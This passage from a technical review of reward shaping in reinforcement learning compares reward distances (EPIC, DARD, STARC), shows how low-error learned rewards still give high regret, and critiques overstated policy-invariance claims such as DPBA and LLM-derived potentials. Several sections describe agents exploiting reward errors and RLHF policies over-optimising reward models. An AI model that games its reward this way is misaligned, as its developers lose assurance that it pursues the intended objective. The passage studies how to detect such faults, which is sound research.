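- For a cost, the average fitted potential of the starting states must match the budget shift.

### Distances between rewards

When the residual isn't zero, a distance between the two rewards can help to show how much the difference matters. It should ignore changes that don't affect behaviour, so researchers first convert each reward to a standard form. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such distance, EPIC, which uses

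R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently. Raising Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, and raising Φ(s′) raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, so the changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which positive scaling doesn't affect because it leaves ρ unchanged.

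A small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the return on the original reward that an agent loses by optimising the replacement instead. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most the distance times 16K/(1 − γ) times the size of the original reward. K is the largest ratio, over all transitions and time steps, of a transition's probability under an optimal policy for either reward to its probability in the sample. With 10 states, 4 actions and uniform sampling, K can be as high as 400. For γ = 0.9, the multiplier is then 64,000, so only a tiny distance gives a useful guarantee. However, the bound covers any environment whose transitions the sample represents well enough.

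EPIC evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, where a learned reward may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a distance that ignores the same changes as EPIC but draws next states from a model of the environment. In a robot-arm task, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as closer to the true reward than one fitted to numerical labels (distances of 0.165 and 0.182), but agents trained on the preference-based reward earned 33, compared with 82 for the other. DARD ranked the two correctly. However, it relies on the environment not changing much, and it is sensitive to noise where neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards. The paper doesn't prove a regret bound.

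Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore successor redistribution. One standard form is

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

where S′ follows the true transition probabilities and V is the value function of a fixed policy, such as acting at random. A potential lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so it cancels. The method then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. If the replacement favours a switch from one policy to another, the loss on the original reward is at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst returns. Some switch also loses at least a smaller constant times the same product, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The constants depend on the environment.

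In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. In larger environments, the distances must be estimated, and the estimates can be far off. The true distance between a robot-arm reward and a shaped version of it is 0, but sampling gave an estimate of 0.90 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order, but they couldn't confirm that two rewards were equivalent. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) notes that computing value functions can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. It proposes a distance that needs no value functions and tolerates small samples better than EPIC.

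On a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1, a value of 0.5 indicates moderate agreement between two rewards. Two rewards of length 1 at right angles are √2 apart, and half of that is 0.71. EPIC also gives 0.71 when the correlation is zero. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses this STARC scale but places unrelated rewards near 0.5, which is lower than the calculation gives.

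None of these distances is enough on its own to show that a transformed cost keeps the same policies acceptable. Doubling every cost leaves all three distances at zero, but if the budget stays at 0.5, the limit on p in the two-route example falls from 0.375 to 0.0625.

All three also need the original reward. A designer who has only a person's judgement to compare against can use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which measures how well a reward's ranking of runs agrees with the person's. If the rankings agree on nine of ten pairs of runs and disagree on one, with no ties, the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient.

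### Low error with high regret

A learned reward can match the original closely on average and still produce a bad policy. Suppose the original reward is 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and B makes up one in a thousand recorded actions. The learned reward is exact for A but gives B 5. Its average error on the data is only 0.005, yet an agent trained on it always takes B and earns 0 under the original reward.

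*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error under a new policy using the error on the training data and a coefficient for how far the policy departs from those data. In the example, the root-mean-square error on the training data is √(0.001 × 25) ≈ 0.158. A policy that always takes B does so 1,000 times as often as B appears in the data, which multiplies the error by up to √1000 ≈ 31.6. The product is 5, which equals the error that the agent exploits. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret that also grows as the data cover the relevant behaviour less well, so no learning method can avoid this kind of dependence in the worst case.

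*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is also not always enough by itself to predict how much a policy will exploit the model's errors.

A reward distance can't detect an error that its sample misses. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matched the true reward except near one rarely visited point, where it was higher than at the goal.

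| Source of the sampled transitions | EPIC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Expert | 0.00005 |
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2. The mixture of expert and random actions revealed the problem because the expert often got the agent past the wall, and the random actions then moved it away from the goal.

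### Tests that catch common faults

The most informative test is to build a version of the problem small enough to solve exactly, then compare the optimal and feasible policies under the original and transformed signals. Checking only deterministic policies can miss an error in the budget. In the earlier example of a forgotten budget shift, the two routes' costs become 0.6 and −0.2. The short route still exceeds the budget of 0.5 and the long route still meets it, so checking only these two policies would not reveal the error, even though the limit on p has risen.

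Comparing each policy's cost with the budget reveals the error. The short route was 0.5 over budget and is now only 0.1 over, while the long route was 0.3 under and is now 0.7 under. If the gap between cost and budget stays the same for every deterministic policy, or is multiplied by the same positive factor for all of them, the feasible set is unchanged for randomised policies too, because expected cost is linear in a policy's discounted visits to states and actions.

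Other tests work in larger problems:

| Test | Expected result for a correct potential | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the starting states | Each run's return changes by minus the potential of its first state | A budget shift calculated for other starting states |
| End runs by success, failure and time limit | The same change for all runs from one starting state | A nonzero potential at an ending |
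| Change the discount factor | The same optimal policies as the original reward with the new factor | An old discount factor left in the shaping code |
| Train an agent on D alone | No policy earns more than another from the same start | A profitable loop |
| Use a random or reversed potential in a small problem | The same final performance, perhaps after longer training | An error hidden by a helpful potential |

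The last test is useful because a potential that points towards the goal may lead the agent there even if a programming error stops the terms from cancelling. Bahrpeyma lists profitable cycles, unintended incentives to end a run and poor scaling among the faults to look for in reward code that language models write.

During training, the program should log the original and transformed reward and cost for each run, along with their averages across runs. If the transformed return rises while the original return stays flat or falls, that is an early sign that the agent is exploiting the transformation.

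A report of the results should state the claim, the discount factor, how episode endings are handled, the source of the tested transitions, and the largest residual and the transition where it occurred. Researchers should also fix the budget before training and report the original reward and cost for every random seed. Missing details can make a claim impossible to check. For example, Bahrpeyma describes a 2026 preprint in which Müller and Kudenko retrain a potential during learning and state that this preserves the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma couldn't confirm this because the description doesn't specify whether the program updates both potentials in each stored step.

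### Outside the sampled transitions

Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that only observes a reward's outputs, including training a policy and watching what it does, gives information only about the transitions it visits. If a fault affects one transition in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 transitions misses it 37% of the time. A trained agent doesn't sample at random and may seek out the transition that the test missed.

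Inspecting the code can cover transitions that no sample contains. If the program accepts any function Φ, computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) itself and sets Φ to zero at endings, the result is a potential term on every transition, even if Φ is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Bahrpeyma suggests restricting automatic reward design so that a language model proposes a potential instead of a complete reward.

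## Whether claims of losslessness have misled safety practice

Because checks take time, a designer may treat a theorem about losslessness as a reason to skip them. This can go wrong in three ways: the theorem may be false, it may depend on an assumption that the designer's system breaks, or it may hold exactly, in which case the new signal keeps every fault of the old one.

| Error | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
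|---|---|---|
| False theorem | A case that meets every stated condition, yet the acceptable policies change | A new proof or a weaker claim |
| True theorem, broken assumption | A condition that fails, and a change in the acceptable policies that disappears once the condition holds | A change to the program |
| True theorem, bad objective | Unwanted behaviour that is also optimal under the original signal | A different reward or cost |

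This evidence would show an error, but not that the error misled anyone. For that, someone must have relied on the claim, for instance by skipping a test, and ended up with a worse result because of it.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

The best-documented false theorem concerns advice. People find it easier to reward particular actions than to write down a potential. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), which extended potentials to actions, proposed a way to incorporate arbitrary advice without altering the optimal policy, but the advice had to be expressed as a potential. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed learning the potential from any reward the adviser chose, "with the same guarantee".

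Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), alongside the agent's own. After each step, Φ(s, a) moves towards

−advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

and the agent receives the shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Once Φ has settled, this term equals the advice on average, so the agent is training on the sum of the task reward and the advice. An arbitrary reward added to the task can change which policy is best. The method therefore can't preserve the optimal policies unless the agent corrects for the potential when it chooses an action.

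Harutyunyan and colleagues considered this correction. They argued that the agent should add back the initial potential, Φ₀, so starting Φ at zero would make the correction unnecessary. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this argument is wrong. When a sum starts at time t, the telescoping leaves −Φₜ(s, a), so the agent needs to add back the potential at time t. The initial potential is the right correction only for the agent's first decision.

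Suppose action A ends the run with a reward of 1, action B ends it with a reward of 0.5, and the adviser gives 1 for B. The potential of B starts at 0 and settles at −1, while that of A stays at 0. B then earns 0.5 + 0 − (−1) = 1.5, so the agent prefers it to A. Adding back the current potential lowers B to 0.5, so the agent prefers A again, but adding back the initial potential of 0 leaves B at 1.5.

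The original experiments didn't reveal the error because they tested only good advice. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the adviser rewarded moves to the right and down. In a pole-balancing task, it rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Behboudian and colleagues ran both tasks again, with small differences in the second, and DPBA again sped up learning. They then tried bad advice in a grid of four squares, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and the adviser gave 1 for moves away from it. Over 50 runs, DPBA didn't converge to the optimal policy, even with more random exploration at the start, but an agent that added back the current potential did.

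However, the corrected method learned more slowly with good advice than an agent with no advice did. Good advice keeps pushing the potential further below zero, so the current potential that the agent adds back is more negative than the potentials that shaped its earlier rewards. This makes the recommended actions look worse than they are.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which doesn't change the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. PIES found the optimal policy despite bad advice and sped up learning with good advice. But the researchers matched the length of the decay to the quality of the advice, using about 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice in the small grid. A designer who doesn't know how good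 the advice is can't match the decay to it, and bad advice still influences the agent until ξ reaches zero.

The false claim stood for five years, and Harutyunyan also co-wrote the paper that corrected it. The same group went beyond simulated advisers in *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, where Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues let people advise a game-playing agent while it learned, using what they called a novel potential-based framework. If the framework was DPBA, the false guarantee mattered more there than in the original tests, because people sometimes give bad advice, though this was still a demonstration with a video game.

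In a 2026 comparison that checked for overstated guarantees, Bahrpeyma moved DPBA from the methods with exact guarantees to those with none. But the same comparison lists the token rewards of Chan and colleagues as provably preserving the optimum, although the earlier example with answers X and Y shows that they can make an agent choose the worse answer.

### Potentials from language and vision-language models

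A language model can judge progress towards almost any goal, but it makes mistakes. Potentials are attractive because mistakes that enter only through them may slow learning but shouldn't change the goal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) makes this argument for a hybrid agent. A language model writes a list of subgoals and scores each state from 0 to 1 for progress towards the current subgoal, and another program learns which actions to take. The paper states that the optimal policies stay the same "regardless of how wrong the LLM's scores are at individual states".

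The theorem of Ng and colleagues would support this if the shaping term were γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), where g is the current subgoal and g′ the next one. Instead, both the proposition and the algorithm use

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

which scores both states against the old subgoal. When the subgoal changes, the next term subtracts Φ(s′, g′), which doesn't cancel Φ(s′, g). An amount of γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)] remains. It is largest when the agent has just completed one subgoal and made no progress on the next, so it acts as a bonus for completing subgoals.

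This bonus can change the best policy. Suppose γ is 0.9 and potentials are zero where runs end. The agent can leave a room immediately for a reward of 1, or pick up a useless key first and leave one step later, for a return of 0.9. The language model's plan has two subgoals, picking up the key and then leaving. The agent's score is 0 at the start, and once it has the key, its score is 1 for the first subgoal and 0 for the second. Picking up the key therefore earns a bonus of 0.9, which raises the detour's return to 1.8 and makes it better than leaving immediately. Scoring the next state against the new subgoal would remove the bonus. Unnecessary subgoals are common. In a test on 20 grid tasks, the language model's plans contained an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in a hand-written solution.

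Hounwanou and colleagues also checked their proposition numerically, but on a problem with three states and no changes of subgoal, so the check couldn't reveal this fault. They also left the potential nonzero where the run ended. None of the four potentials they tried changed the optimal policy, but others would. Apart from a shared constant, finishing the task has a value of 0.9 plus 0.81 times the final potential, while the best policy that never finishes has a value of about −0.47. Never finishing is therefore optimal if the final potential is below about −1.7. The language model's scores are never negative, but the proposition covers any bounded potential.

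*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids subgoals. Müller and Kudenko show pairs of images from a robot task to a small vision-language model and ask which image is closer to the goal. They train a network on the answers, scale its output to between 0 and 0.9, and use it as the potential, which they set to zero where runs end. As new answers arrive, the program retrains the network and recomputes the shaping rewards in its stored data. Müller and Kudenko cite the theorem on potentials that change over time to argue that the optimal policies stay the same.

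Bahrpeyma objects that the published description leaves unclear whether the program updates both potentials in each stored step, which is necessary for the terms to cancel. Even if it does, the guarantee comes from the older theorem on fixed potentials, reapplied each time the potentials change, and not from the cited theorem. The published algorithm recomputes the shaping rewards from the updated network, which most naturally means updating both potentials, and checking a few lines of code would settle the matter. If both are updated, the open question is whether training still works while the shaping rewards keep changing.

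Every run in these experiments stops at a time limit. Setting the potential to zero at that limit is correct only if the program doesn't add an estimate of later reward.

The experiments support the claim that bad labels do limited damage. The vision-language models' preferences were correct between 48% and 75% of the time, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. On the two tasks where the labels were no better than this, shaped agents still did slightly better than agents with only the task reward. When Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with artificial labels that were always wrong, the agents learned more slowly at first but still learned the task. In contrast, an approach that added a learned score directly to the reward interfered with learning on three of five tasks.

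### Preserving a bad objective

Müller and Kudenko describe their method as "inherently resilient against reward hacking". It may be resilient to mistakes by the vision-language model, but it isn't resilient to mistakes in the task reward. Their kitchen robot earns 1 for each step in which the target object is in its goal position and nothing otherwise. The robot isn't penalized for knocking over something else on the way, except through lost time, and a correct potential preserves this omission exactly.

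Learned reward models carry a similar risk. Bahrpeyma identifies their main danger as over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. Spreading the score over tokens without changing any answer's total would preserve the incentive to produce these answers. If the denser signal also speeds up learning, the policy may learn to produce them sooner.

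Low-impact agents, which are meant to do a task without disturbing their surroundings, use potentials for a different purpose. In 2021, Vamplew and co-authors proposed an agent that treats its task and its impact as separate objectives, measures impact with a potential, and combines the two using non-linear rules. The theorem on adding a potential to a reward doesn't apply to this design, because here the potential is the safety signal.

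Suppose the potential is minus the number of objects out of place, with no discounting. Moving a vase adds −1 to the total and putting it back adds +1, so the total counts only lasting changes. That seems reasonable for a vase. But a robot that switches off a smoke alarm while it works and switches it on again afterwards also has a total impact of zero, even though a fire could have started in the meantime. The sum correctly measures the change in potential, but the potential doesn't account for temporary danger.

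The usual shaping rules can disable such a signal. If an engineer sets the final potential to zero, as Grześ recommends for shaping, the last step cancels every earlier penalty. Discounting also weakens the signal. With γ = 0.9 and the standard shaping formula, the penalty for leaving one object out of place is 0.35 if the run ends after 10 steps but 0.005 if it ends after 50, so the agent can reduce the penalty by taking longer.

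### The case for the defence

Potential shaping solved a real problem, because a correct potential removes the incentive that kept Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent riding in circles.

Many researchers also state the limits of their results. Hounwanou and colleagues claim only that the optimal policies stay the same, and leave open whether their agent learns faster or does better than others. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) do not claim even this. Their method uses a pretrained model to place an agent's progress on a scale of ordered milestones and rewards changes in that position. It then discounts later rewards by an extra factor ρ, which stops the potentials from cancelling. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the potential one step ahead keeps a weight of 0.5, and the one after that keeps 0.25. The agent therefore gets credit for when it makes progress as well as for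 the outcome. Zhao and colleagues state that this is "not the classical policy-invariant shaping construction". In all six comparisons, their method raised success rates over training on outcomes alone, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

An exact theorem also narrows down the possible causes when training fails. If an engineer has confirmed that the added term is a true potential, the remaining possible causes are the original reward, exploration, approximation and the training algorithm. An arbitrary bonus could itself have changed the goal. The theorem also helps locate the error in a faulty transformation, because writing out the sum shows which terms fail to cancel. In DPBA the problem was the correction term, and in the hybrid agent it is one subgoal in one formula.

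### From research papers to safety practice

There is good evidence that some research papers claim more than their theorems establish. Examples include the papers on DPBA, the hybrid agent, the token rewards of Chan and colleagues, and the stop labels of Gelo and colleagues, and researchers still dispute when DPO is equivalent to training on a reward. The mistakes tend to occur where the short telescoping proof needs extra care, such as when the subgoal changes, there is a discount factor, or the reward uses later information. Experiments can miss these mistakes by testing only cases where the claim holds, as when DPBA was tested with good advice and the hybrid agent with a fixed subgoal.

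The evidence that claims of losslessness have misled safety practice is much weaker. None of these papers traces harm in a deployed system to a false theorem, a broken assumption or a faithfully preserved bad objective. They study algorithms, mostly on benchmarks, and don't investigate accidents, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that no such harm has occurred. The consequences they document are limited to simulations, including simulated grids where replacing a constraint with a reward correction produced unsafe policies. Of the four overstated claims, the one by Gelo and colleagues is closest to safety practice, and its error from discounting makes the constraint stricter, provided the predicted totals are never negative.

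To link an accident to one of these errors, investigators would need the original signal, the transformed signal and the trained policy. They would also need to know which decisions the team based on the claim of equivalence. An account of the agent's behaviour alone wouldn't be enough, because a bad original reward, a faulty transformation or incomplete training could each lead a robot to damage its surroundings.

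A gap in current methods gives some reason for concern. Bahrpeyma counts 21 methods that revise an added reward during training. Six have an exact guarantee and six adjust the added reward according to measured performance, but none has both features. The selection isn't exhaustive, and a method could combine the two. Still, the methods in this group with the strongest guarantees don't use the measurements that could reveal a harmful signal during training.
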